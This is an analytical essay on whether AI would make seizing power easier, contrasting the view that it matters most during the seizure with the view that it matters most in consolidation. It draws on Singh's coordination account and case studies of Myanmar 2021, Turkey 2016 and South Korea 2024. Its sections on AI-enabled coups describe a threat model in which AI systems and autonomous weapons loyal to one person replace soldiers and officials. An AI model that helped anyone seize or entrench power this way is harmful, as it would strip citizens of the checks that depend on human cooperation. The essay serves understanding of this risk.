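# Speed and Leadership Strikes: Would AI Change How Power Is Seized?

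## What a seizure of power requires, and why AI might change it

A coup d'état is a sudden, illegal takeover of a government by people inside the state, most often soldiers. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 percent in Latin America and half in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, according to a count by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Established democracies have had very few coup attempts.

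Researchers have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence would make seizing power easier, and at what point it would help most. Some argue that it would help most in the first hours, when it could help attackers strike a government's leaders and cut the lines they use to give orders before anyone can organize a defence. Others reply that plotters managed well enough without AI, and that it would matter more afterwards, when a new ruler has to make a country obey. The dispute is no longer purely theoretical, since attackers captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader in February.

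Much of the disagreement is about the stages of taking power. The seizure itself is the hours or days in which new rulers illegally take control of a state. Consolidation is the following weeks to years, in which they get the army, the administration and the public to obey them. In entrenchment, they make their position so secure that hardly anyone can reverse it. Plotters can seize power and lose it before consolidating, as some did within three days in Gabon in 1964.

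What a seizure of power requires also depends on who attempts it. In a military coup, members of the armed forces illegally take over the government. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, told Daniel Filan how this usually happens. A senior general sends battalions to occupy important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and declares victory on the radio, and the declaration becomes more credible as people notice that nobody is opposing it. In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader already in office illegally takes more power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades and an authoritarian state by 2020, and where it is hard to say which day the coup happened. A leader who attempts a self-coup starts with the command network (the people,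 links and procedures through which orders reach armed forces and officials), which mutinous officers have to capture or bypass.

### Why soldiers go along

In *Seizing Power*, the most influential recent account of how military coups succeed, Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority). He rejects two familiar views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins and as an election that the more popular side wins. The book combines a statistical study of coup attempts worldwide with hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

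In Singh's account, few officers want to fire on their own army. Officers told him that they were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz's review of his book in The Strategy Bridge, and Singh takes this as the reason coups shed so little blood. But backing the loser is very dangerous, and an officer in his barracks on the night of a coup can hardly tell who is winning, so officers watch one another.

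Before a coup, this mutual watching protects the government. Even soldiers who despise it obey, because each expects the others to arrest anyone who mutinies. Plotters have to reverse that expectation by persuading officers that most of the army has already joined the coup. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

This is why coup plotters have long tried to seize radio stations. A broadcast reaches every garrison at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it too. Occupied ministries and a captured president make the announcement easier to believe, as does silence from the other side. Sometimes a meeting is enough. Davidson, relaying Singh's account to Filan, describes plotters who gather the top commanders and tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and no one objects. Erica De Bruin, another scholar of coups, describes the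 extreme case in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Plotters who have coordinated widely beforehand need no visible troop movements and "simply announce that they have taken power".

### How one unit can prevail over nine

Suppose two commanders have troops in the capital and both prefer the existing government. Each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to resist the coup or accept it. Because both commanders are loyal, this case is harder for the plotters than Singh's own model, a game called the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to match each other but favour different outcomes. The numbers below are invented and show how much the commander who is choosing values each result.

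| | The other resists | The other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| He resists | 3 | −5 |
| He accepts | 0 | 2 |

If both resist, the government survives. If both accept, they live under rulers they like less. If they split, the lone resister loses and faces a firing squad, while the other has to help crush him. Let *p* be the probability the commander gives to his colleague resisting. Resisting is then worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, and accepting is worth 2(1 − *p*), so resisting is better only if *p* is above 0.7. If a loyal commander thinks his loyal colleague is 60 percent likely to resist, he will accept the coup, and so will the colleague if he reasons the same way.

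Suppose an army has ten units. Plotters control one, and the commanders of the other nine would each resist if confident that most of the others would. Two outcomes are stable, with the same weapons and private opinions in each: all nine resist and the coup collapses, or none resists and it succeeds. The plotters' unit could never beat the other nine, but it can change what their commanders believe about one another. Davidson told Filan that two thirds of an army who know they agree will defeat the remaining third, but that a tenth may prevail over commanders who are afraid to ask around. An even smaller fraction succeeded in Ghana in 1966, when 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah's government, according to Ruth First's *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970).

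Expectations do not fully explain why coups succeed or fail. Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge that plotters have held the broadcasters and still lost, as in Turkey in 2016. DW's *Benin* (2025) reports another case from December 2025, when a coup attempt failed even though soldiers had announced on state television that they had removed the president. Singh answers that the message must also be convincing, and he blames the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela on a garbled one. That may be right, but almost any failure could be explained that way after the fact. Rabinowitz has a better counterexample in the Ghanaian attempt of 1967, which Singh treats as a near success of messaging but which ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. However, the Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain if coups are battles, because it failed although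 all the senior officers supported it.

According to Hamilton College, where she teaches, De Bruin found that counterbalancing, the practice of keeping rival security forces beside the army, makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist. In the example above, if a palace guard expects a purge whether or not it surrenders, joint acceptance might be worth −5 to its commander instead of 2. His threshold then drops from 0.7 to zero, and he fights if there is any chance that someone will join him. Once he is visibly fighting, the other commanders have reason to raise their own estimates of *p*.

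### The claim that AI matters most at the seizure

If the outcome turns on a few hours of uncertainty, an attacker who can silence the defenders during those hours has a great advantage. The claim for AI builds on this. A central term in it is decapitation: killing, capturing or isolating a government's top leaders so that it cannot direct a response. As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

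1. To stop a seizure, defenders need leaders to order resistance, communications to carry the order, and time to act on it.
2. AI could remove all three, through weapons that find and strike leaders, hacking that cuts the command network, and speed that leaves no time.
3. Defenders who have lost all three cannot organize a response before the new rulers are in control.
4. AI therefore matters most at the moment of seizure.

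The first premise has decent support in the case of leaders. The conventional wisdom of the 1960s, as First summed it up, was "arrest the person of the president, and you arrest the state". In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) tested this with data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. He found that coups were significantly more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely when the regime had set up a presidential guard. The correlation between capture and success doesn't show how much the capture itself contributes, since well-prepared plotters are more likely both to reach the president and to win.

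Communications are harder to monopolize now than when a capital had one radio station. De Bruin and her co-authors argue, in an article summarized by Hamilton College, that social media have kept both plotters and governments from controlling what people hear in recent African coups. An attacker now has more channels to silence, which could make automated hacking more useful or make the job too big.

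The fullest treatment of AI and coups is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and strategic planning. They calculate that a system thinking ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do 30 days of human thinking in one day, and that one thinking a hundred times as fast would do 300. Most of that thinking, though, would go into preparation, before the defenders have anything to respond to. After the first visible act, the pace depends partly on how fast trucks and aircraft can move and partly on how quickly frightened officers decide what to do.

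The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish that AI could determine the outcome of a seizure. The conclusion is that AI matters *most* at that stage, but the premises don't cover any other stage. Someone who accepts all three can still think that AI would make a larger difference to what happens after the seizure.

### The opposing claim

The opposing view is that what usually keeps rulers from lasting, unchecked power is their dependence on other people, rather than the difficulty of overthrowing a government. Davidson and colleagues note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without AI. Most of the resulting governments still did not gain that kind of power. Armies need soldiers, ministries need civil servants and economies need workers, and all of them can refuse to cooperate, strike, leak or change sides. Davidson told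 Filan of a military regime in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

Sufficiently capable AI would remove this dependence. A ruler could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone, and then do without even the allies who had helped him take power. Civil disobedience and strikes would lose much of their force, since machines could do the strikers' work. On this view, AI would improve an attacker's odds of seizing power, which people already knew how to do, and would then let him rule without needing other people's cooperation, which no ruler has ever been able to do.

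The argument is strong, but the 200 coups support it less than they seem to, because they tended to happen in countries that mix elements of democracy and autocracy. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so the seizure itself has been the obstacle. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove that obstacle too, through autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. If one person controlled such weapons, he would not need to win over any soldiers. Davidson suggested to Filan that control of a tenth of an automated force might suffice if the rest defaulted to doing nothing in a crisis. AI would then matter during the seizure as well, but more because of who controls the weapons than because of their speed.

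Davidson and colleagues cite three cases from a book by De Bruin as evidence of how little force a coup has needed: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. All three cases look different on closer examination.

Gabon is a poor example of a successful coup. Davidson and colleagues date the coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964, and First lists it as "reversed by French intervention". Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* gives it the same code as failed attempts such as the Ghanaian one of 1967. Scholars commonly count a coup as successful only if the new rulers last a week, and Gabon's lasted about two days. The plotters had taken nearly every step that, on Singh's account, should help a coup succeed. They had dragged President Léon Mba from his bed, seized the radio station, the post office and the airport, and put Mba on the air to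 announce his resignation.

Sixty paratroopers were enough in Dahomey, a figure First also gives, but the number alone is misleading because the regime had few defenders left and its senior commanders were all within reach. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1967) reported that paratroop and armoured units put President Soglo and most senior officers under house arrest in a single night, at the end of a week in which a general strike had paralysed the country. The army's chief of staff, Alphonse Alley, had ordered those units into Cotonou during the strike. He went on to head the new government, though the CIA was unsure what part he had played in the coup.

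The Ghanaian figure is the number of people who started the coup. Meredith and Duodu put it at eight, all men dismissed from the army, in *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a newspaper dispatch from Accra in January 1982. The men seized three armoured cars and drove around Burma Camp, the main barracks, calling for support. Few responded at first, and the men shot dead an officer who objected. Several hours later, word spread that Jerry Rawlings, a popular airman who had already led one coup, was behind them. The camp then joined in, troops took the airport, army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed without a struggle.

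So the small numbers reflect how few others were willing to fight, as Singh would predict, and are a poor guide to the force a plotter would need against people who do resist. They are still evidence against the idea that seizing power used to require a technical edge, because eight men with smuggled rifles and a famous name had none.

### The attacker's window and the response time

An attacker's speed matters only relative to the defenders' speed. The attacker's window is the time from the first visible act of a seizure until armed units and officials treat the new rulers' position as settled. The response time is how long defenders need to notice the attack, reach one another, agree on what to do and act. A defence can succeed only if the response time is shorter than the window.

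Each kind of attack mainly delays a different step in the defenders' response. Surprise and deception delay detection. Troops who appear to be on an exercise, or a forged report that all is quiet, can delay the start of the response by an hour. A cyberattack on the command network mainly delays communication among the defenders, but it also delays detection if it feeds officers false information. Decapitation mainly delays agreement. The surviving officials may know exactly what has happened and have working telephones, but still lose time deciding who may now give orders. If the missing leader was also the only link between the army and the police, his loss delays contact between them too. Armed attacks on the defenders' units, including attacks with drones and autonomous weapons, delay the last step, when the defenders act.

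An attacker can also shorten the window by making the new rulers look settled sooner. Broadcasts do this, and convincing fabricated messages from respected commanders might do it better. Defenders can respond with pre-delegation, for example, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to act if the leaders are dead or unreachable. Subordinates then need much less time to reach agreement.

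Gabon shows that an outside power can respond to a coup faster than the government itself. The plotters held President Mba prisoner and controlled the radio, so the government in effect could not respond. French help was on its way eleven hours after the plotters woke Mba, according to Time's *Gabon, West Germany*. Time also reports that paratroopers began landing at Libreville at 2 p.m., on a runway that the rebels had not blocked. The next day French forces took the rebels' camp in a five-hour fight that killed at least 18 Gabonese soldiers, and Mba was president again on 20 February, according to Facts On File's *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964).

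Capturing Gabon's president should have delayed agreement on a French intervention, since he could no longer invite foreign troops, but a defence treaty had already settled most of that agreement. Gabon's vice president said he had asked for help, but diplomatic sources told Facts On File that the first French soldiers had landed before the time he gave for his appeal. The plotters had taken over one command network, but the response came through another, which ran from Paris to garrisons in Senegal and Congo.

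Accra in 1981 is the harder case for the claim about AI. According to Meredith and Duodu, President Hilla Limann knew of the plot days ahead, including the planned date and roughly who was involved. He made no special preparations. When the eight men set out, he was free at home, his government still held army headquarters and the radio station, and the barracks took several hours to change sides. He had all three things the first premise lists.

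## Myanmar in 2021 and Turkey in 2016: leaders seized and leaders missed

Unlike Limann in Ghana, Myanmar's elected leaders had no chance to organize a defence on the morning of 1 February 2021, because the army had arrested them overnight and cut the telephones. In Turkey on 15 July 2016, plotters went after the same kinds of targets but missed the president. He spoke to the country on live television by mobile phone, and by morning the coup had failed. Neither group of plotters had help from AI.

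### The night of the coup in Myanmar

Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, ruled the country for decades and kept a share of power after partial civilian rule began in 2010. In the November 2020 election, the National League for Democracy (NLD), the party of de facto leader Aung San Suu Kyi, won 396 seats in parliament and the army-backed party won 33, according to Global Voices' *What happened in Myanmar on the first day of the coup* (2021). The army alleged fraud. Two days before the new parliament was due to meet, the army denied that it would violate the constitution, and many people concluded there would be no coup. Frontier Myanmar's *Tatmadaw seizes power under state of emergency to rule for a year* reports that talks failed the next day because the government refused to postpone the opening of parliament.

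Rumours went round the capital that evening. In *The view from Nay Pyi Taw*, Ei Ei Toe Lwin describes covering the coup there as a reporter. A source close to the army phoned to say that the situation "will not be good tonight". At about 11:30 p.m. another source told her to expect a busy night and to watch the army's television channel, which was showing a programme about Buddhism. More messages came at about 2:30 a.m., and she thinks soldiers began detaining the government's leaders minutes later. Senior politicians had probably heard something too, since a visiting journalist had three hours' warning, but they were still at home when the soldiers came.

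Taipei Times (2021) reports that other soldiers had already broken into data centres across the country at midnight and cut internet cables, and that they held staff at gunpoint at one centre where employees resisted. Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters* reports that the soldiers ordered telecom technicians to switch off the internet, and that they also cut wires without knowing what they were cutting.

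These methods worked slowly and incompletely. NetBlocks (2021), a group that monitors internet access, measured disruptions from about 3 a.m. Connectivity fell to 75 percent of normal, then to 50 percent by 8 a.m. The pattern suggested a central order that operators obeyed one after another. Internet Society's *National shutdown* notes that providers went down at different times and to different degrees, which suggests that the army could not disconnect them all from a single point.

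In the early hours two generals came to President Win Myint's residence and told him to resign on grounds of ill health. He said he was in good health. They warned that refusing would bring him harm, but he still refused, according to court testimony in Myanmar Now's *Generals threatened 'harm' to President Win Myint*. Soldiers also detained ministers and the heads of regional governments. About 400 lawmakers had gathered in the capital for the opening of parliament, and the army confined them to their housing compound, with police inside and soldiers outside.

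Shortly after 8 a.m. the army's television channel announced a year-long state of emergency under article 417 of the constitution. The army named Vice President Myint Swe, its own appointee, as acting president, and he transferred all powers to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Article 417 leaves it to the president to declare an emergency, as the legal scholar Melissa Crouch pointed out in a Frontier Myanmar report that day. The army seemed to be relying on another article, which lets the vice president act when the presidency falls vacant. That would explain why the generals wanted a resignation letter, though they went ahead without one.

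Phone and internet service began to return around noon, and many people learned only then that their leaders were under arrest. The seizure had taken about six hours, from the first detentions to the decree, and the blackout had lasted about nine.

Singh's coordination account has little to explain here, since the commander-in-chief ordered the coup himself and the army obeyed him. For armed units, the attacker's window had nearly closed before the blackout began, so gaps in the blackout did the generals no harm. Broadband in Yangon, the largest city, stayed up all morning. The NLD's spokesman, Myo Nyunt, was still free and, speaking to Reuters by telephone, asked supporters "not to respond rashly" and to act according to the law. He could reach the outside world, but no armed force would have answered a call for help. A faster strike or a complete blackout could hardly have improved the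 result for the generals.

### Who has ruled Myanmar since

The first organized refusal came two days later, on 3 February, when staff at 70 hospitals and medical departments in 30 towns stopped work, according to Egypt Independent's *Myanmar doctors stop work to protest coup as UN considers response*. Teachers, students and engineers at a mobile operator linked to the army soon joined them, though Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work* reports that most civil servants stayed at work.

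As protests grew, the army cut internet access again, far more heavily than it had for the coup itself. On 6 and 7 February connectivity dropped to about 15 percent of normal, whereas on the morning of the coup it had never gone below half. From 15 February NetBlocks recorded near-total shutdowns on 72 consecutive nights. In mid-March the army also cut mobile data around the clock, and from 2 April, Reuters reported, only fixed lines worked, which few people had. The shutdowns damaged the economy, including the army's own businesses, and did not stop the opposition from forming an armed resistance and a rival government during those same weeks.

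The armed resistance started with very few weapons. In Kalay, a town in the north-west, one local group began with seven guns and soon had 15, mostly hunting weapons made by blacksmiths, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Local uprisings emerge to challenge Myanmar's army*. Its members held target practice in a forest on 26 March and held off an assault by troops on 28 March. Wilson Center's *One Year On* dates the start of open fighting to the day of that assault, eight weeks after the coup. Over the following months, the army used artillery, airstrikes and helicopter gunships against populated areas, according to Crisis Group's *Taking Aim at the Tatmadaw* (2021).

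The rival National Unity Government followed in April. Elected lawmakers and representatives of ethnic groups set it up, according to BTI (2026), an index of political change, and in September it declared a "defensive war" on the army. A more complete first strike might have made a difference here. The army had held some 400 lawmakers in one compound but told them on 3 February to leave within 24 hours. If it had kept them all, a rival government would have found it harder to claim the authority of the 2020 election. But no target list from January would have included the nurses who went on strike or the men with the hunting guns. The army also could not have reached the ethnic armed organizations in the borderlands, which had been fighting the central government for decades. At least four of them gave several thousand young people basic training that spring.

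More than five years later, the war continues and has killed over 100,000 people, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar civil war nears a rare opening for talks* (2026). *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026), from ISP-Myanmar, a research institute that tracks the conflict, counts 101 towns that the army has lost since the coup and 22 that it had retaken by June 2026. It estimates that the army has recovered about 9 percent of the land it lost. Estimates of how much of the country resistance forces control vary with what they include. The New York Times' *Myanmar's Civil War Started With a Coup 5 Years Ago* (2026) reported in June that rebel militias controlled more than half the country. ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) gives 39 percent, but covers only territory connected with one large resistance offensive that began in October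 2023 and the battles that followed it.

The army has had the advantage in recent fighting. Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026, after an election that critics dismissed as a sham (The New Indian Express, *Myanmar's leader accuses Southeast Asian bloc of unfair treatment*, 2026). Constituencies across 102 townships could not vote because of the fighting (Deccan Chronicle, *Myanmar President Details Future Strategy, Rejects ASEAN Peace Plan*, 2026). In November, state media announced the capture of a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). Two weeks later, an ethnic army in the north took an army outpost and cut a supply route from Mandalay (DVB, *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State*, 2026). The main opposition alliance now says it is open to negotiation, and one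 analyst told Reuters that it seems to have given up on overthrowing the army. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, still considers a decisive victory unlikely in the near term (*Myanmar outlook*, 2026).

So the seizure has partly succeeded. The generals have held the capital and the central government since the first morning, and one of them is now president. But after more than five years, they have not finished consolidating power.

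### The night of the coup attempt in Turkey

In July 2016 part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States and denied any part in it.

The plotters lost the element of surprise before they began. According to Turkish prosecutors, they had planned to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July. On the afternoon of the 15th, an army major went to the national intelligence agency and reported a plan to abduct its director. The agency alerted the general staff, which ordered military aircraft to stay on the ground. The plotters realized someone had talked and brought the start forward to 8:30 p.m. As a result, tanks appeared on a bridge in Istanbul on a Friday evening, when millions of people were awake and could turn on a television.

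The timeline below combines The Guardian's *Coup timeline* (2016) and KSL's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour* with three Turkish newspaper accounts: Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*, Daily Sabah's *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016) and Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 2.14 The occupation of TRT* (2016). Daily Sabah and Yeni Şafak support the government.

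| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 p.m. | Tanks take up positions in Ankara and on the Bosphorus bridge in Istanbul | The Guardian |
| 11:05 p.m. | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım says on live television that a group in the army is attempting a coup | KSL |
| 11:11 to 11:55 p.m. | Soldiers enter the Istanbul governor's office, Taksim Square, the stock exchange, a state radio building and the airport control tower | Yeni Şafak |
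| 11:30 p.m. | Soldiers take the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage | Hürriyet Daily News |
| 12:13 a.m. | An anchorwoman on the state broadcaster, TRT, reads the plotters' declaration under duress | KSL |
| 12:20 a.m. | Defence Minister Fikri Işık says that the plotters are outside the chain of command | Daily Sabah |
| 12:26 a.m. | Erdoğan speaks live on the private channel CNN Türk by video call | KSL |
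| 1:10 a.m. | General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army, comes out against the coup | Daily Sabah |
| 2:30 a.m. | Parliament is under bombardment, and a fighter jet shoots down a helicopter that the plotters were using | The Guardian |
| 8:30 a.m. | Akar is free | The Guardian |

The order of the broadcasts hurt the plotters. They made their announcement 103 minutes after the tanks appeared and 68 minutes after the prime minister had told the same audience that only a group within the army was responsible. The defence minister contradicted the announcement seven minutes later, and the president did so six minutes after that.

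Erdoğan had been on holiday in Marmaris, on the south-west coast. He called Hande Fırat, an anchorwoman at CNN Türk, who interviewed him live on her smartphone. He said that a minority in the army had acted outside the chain of command and told people to take to the streets. Crowds were gathering within minutes, in response to his appeal and others, and The Guardian reports that soldiers began to desert their positions. The first arrests came at about 2 a.m., and loyal forces retook TRT. The plotters sent soldiers to the stock exchange before they stormed CNN Türk, and by then the interview had aired.

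The plotters did not control the internet either. A monitoring group reported that Twitter, Facebook and YouTube were blocked from 10:50 p.m., according to Snopes' *Attempted military takeover in Turkey* (2016), but some people still got online and posted pictures of the troops. It is unclear who ordered the block, and it may have been the government, which had restricted social media in earlier crises. A video call still went through despite the block.

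The fighting was much bloodier than in most coups. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parliament building was bombed 11 times, with deputies from the ruling party and the opposition inside. DW's *Military attempt to seize power in Turkey* (2016) put the number of dead at 265.

### The half hour at Marmaris

The plotters had also sent commandos to the president's hotel. According to Erdoğan's spokesman, the president left after intelligence showed three helicopters heading for the resort. Fox News' *How Turkey's military coup failed* reports that nearly 30 commandos arrived half an hour later and searched for him room by room. At least one of his guards died in the clashes.

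The half-hour figure comes from the president's own side, and accounts of when he left conflict. A later timeline in Daily Sabah (2017) has him leaving Marmaris at 12:11 a.m., a quarter of an hour before the call. The same newspaper's chronology from the weekend of the coup has him speaking from Marmaris at 12:30. If the half hour is right, the commandos would have reached the hotel at about 12:40 in the first case and after 1 a.m. in the second, too late in both to stop the broadcast. To catch him before he spoke, they needed to arrive at least half an hour sooner.

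If the plotters had captured Erdoğan before his call, the prime minister and the defence minister would still have been free, and both had access to television. Yıldırım, the prime minister, had already exposed the plotters' bluff without help from the president. But the timelines show large crowds only after Erdoğan's call, and Dündar's statement came 44 minutes after it. Dündar might have spoken out anyway, but a commander deciding whether to resist has good reason to care whether his president is free or captured. Capturing Erdoğan before the call would probably have improved the plotters' chances a good deal, but it's much less clear that it would have given them control of the country, because most of the army had not joined them.

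The leak may well have hurt the plotters more than the late helicopters did. If the coup had started at 3 a.m. as planned, the general staff would have had no warning, the prime minister would have had a smaller audience, and fewer people would have been ready to go out into the streets. Commandos might also have found Erdoğan asleep.

Myanmar's coup succeeded with the country's leaders in custody, and Turkey's failed with the president still free. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capturing a president, because Myanmar's commander-in-chief led the coup, while in Turkey the plotters held the most senior officer hostage. The timings in Turkey are better evidence, because the officers there were divided and had a decision to make.

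### What each side can take from the two coups

Turkey is a good example for those who think AI would matter most during the seizure itself. The plotters lost the contest over what people believed within about two hours of the first tanks appearing, and one private television channel and one mobile phone played a large part in that. With better tools, the plotters might have silenced every broadcaster and mobile network at 10:30 p.m. and known exactly where the president was. Each garrison would then have had to guess what the others were doing.

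Greater speed would not have prevented the first setback, however, which came in the afternoon when one officer revealed the plot. Any plot that needs hundreds of officers runs that risk. AI would reduce the risk only if it let plotters manage with fewer people. That possibility is closer to the argument of Davidson and colleagues about who controls automated forces than to the argument about speed.

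Myanmar is the better example for the other side. Soldiers with rifles and wire cutters isolated the government in one night, even though they left half the internet running. The generals have since lost territory only because of people outside the government whom nobody had thought to arrest. Faster hacking would have done little to stop them.

The army's needs since the coup also fit the claim that AI would be more useful to rulers after they take power. The army has recovered ground partly through conscription, new battlefield tactics and support from China. Many young people have left the country to avoid serving, and ACLED expects the shrinking pool of recruits to limit how far the army can go, a constraint that automated forces would ease.

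## South Korea in December 2024: a self-coup stopped in six hours

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television and sent troops against parliament. He had to lift martial law six hours later. Yoon was already commander-in-chief, whereas the plotters in Turkey had to take the head of their army hostage. A court has since called the episode a "self-coup", according to Newser's *South Korea's Ex-President Appeals His Life Sentence* (2026).

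Yoon, a conservative, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly, which had impeached several of his officials and was cutting his budget. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, and it lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members lift it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* points out that Yoon seemed to have a legal basis on paper. The Constitutional Court later ruled that no such emergency existed.

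Few people knew in advance. Hours before the broadcast, Yoon summoned the heads of the national and Seoul police to a safe house, where they discussed the plan with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. That afternoon, special forces units received orders to prepare for a helicopter mission, which their superiors told them concerned a serious situation with North Korea.

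### The night by the clock

| Time | Minutes after the declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | 0 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:48 p.m. | 21 | The special forces first ask for permission to fly helicopters through restricted airspace |
| 11:04 p.m. | 37 | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly |
| 11:31 p.m. | 64 | The helicopters get permission |
| 11:57 p.m. | 90 | Special forces reach the main building |
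| 12:36 a.m. | 129 | Soldiers break windows and climb in |
| 12:48 a.m. | 141 | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| 1:02 a.m. | 155 | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| 1:11 a.m. | 164 | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 4:27 a.m. | 360 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |

The Assembly's Speaker, Woo Won-shik, called all lawmakers to the building as soon as he heard the news. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, streamed his journey there to 70,000 viewers and urged people to come too. Police stood at the gates, so Lee and Woo each climbed a fence, with Lee still streaming. Other members slipped past the police with help from bystanders, though some never got in.

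Inside, staff piled furniture against the chamber doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. A crowd of about 2,000 gathered outside. Between 12:40 and 12:50, Yoon and Kim ordered two generals to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out, but the session was starting and no soldier reached the chamber. The 190 lawmakers who voted included 18 members of Yoon's party.

The soldiers had left by 1:18, but Yoon kept martial law in place for another three hours. According to the indictment of Kim, the defence minister, Yoon told one general to keep going because he could declare martial law two or three more times. When Kim told him that about 500 soldiers had gone to the Assembly, Yoon complained that he should have sent 1,000.

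### The arrest list and the people who refused

One minute after the declaration, Kim told Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counter-intelligence, to arrest a number of politicians. The Constitutional Court's ruling, printed in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes attempts to locate the Speaker, 14 party leaders, a former chief justice and other recently retired judges for possible arrest. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Lee, Woo and the leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, were on the arrest list. Prosecutors found a message in the arrest teams' group chat telling the teams to drop their other targets and seize those three first.

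Hong said Yoon telephoned him at 10:53 p.m. and told him to help with the arrests, and that he refused. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he ignored a request to track the politicians' locations because doing so without a warrant was illegal. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said he had barred his officers from giving live ammunition to individual soldiers. When he was ordered to drag the lawmakers out, he judged the order illegal and told his troops to stay out of the chamber.

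Many lower-ranking soldiers dawdled. Yoon had also sent troops to the election commission, which he suspected of fraud. Some of the troops sent to one of its buildings drove slowly and stopped at rest areas, and a lawmaker reported that others ate instant noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal.

Men who may go to prison for taking part have a strong reason to say they stalled. Cho ignored the request to track politicians, but he also had his officers seal off the Assembly. A few minutes after the vote, soldiers from the unit that had broken into the building cut the power to part of its basement, which does not suggest reluctance. Still, the Constitutional Court accepted the men's main claim, crediting the quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces".

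### The judgments so far

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains the district court's reasoning. The court held that a president can commit insurrection even by using a constitutional power, if he uses it to stop parliament from functioning for a considerable time. It chose life imprisonment over death partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and because there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. In the same trial Kim received 30 years and Cho 12, and the court acquitted two defendants because the evidence did not show that they shared the aim.

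A Seoul court also sentenced the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in prison in January 2026, eight more than the prosecution had asked for (JURIST, *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*). In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest weeks later. That sentence is final (Kim (2026), *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In August a trial court sentenced the officer who led the special forces unit into the Assembly to 12 years (Financial News (2026), *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years*).

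Yoon was also tried for sending drones over Pyongyang two months before the declaration. The trial court found that he wanted to provoke North Korea into an attack that would justify martial law, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). It sentenced him to 30 years in prison. An appeal court cut the sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

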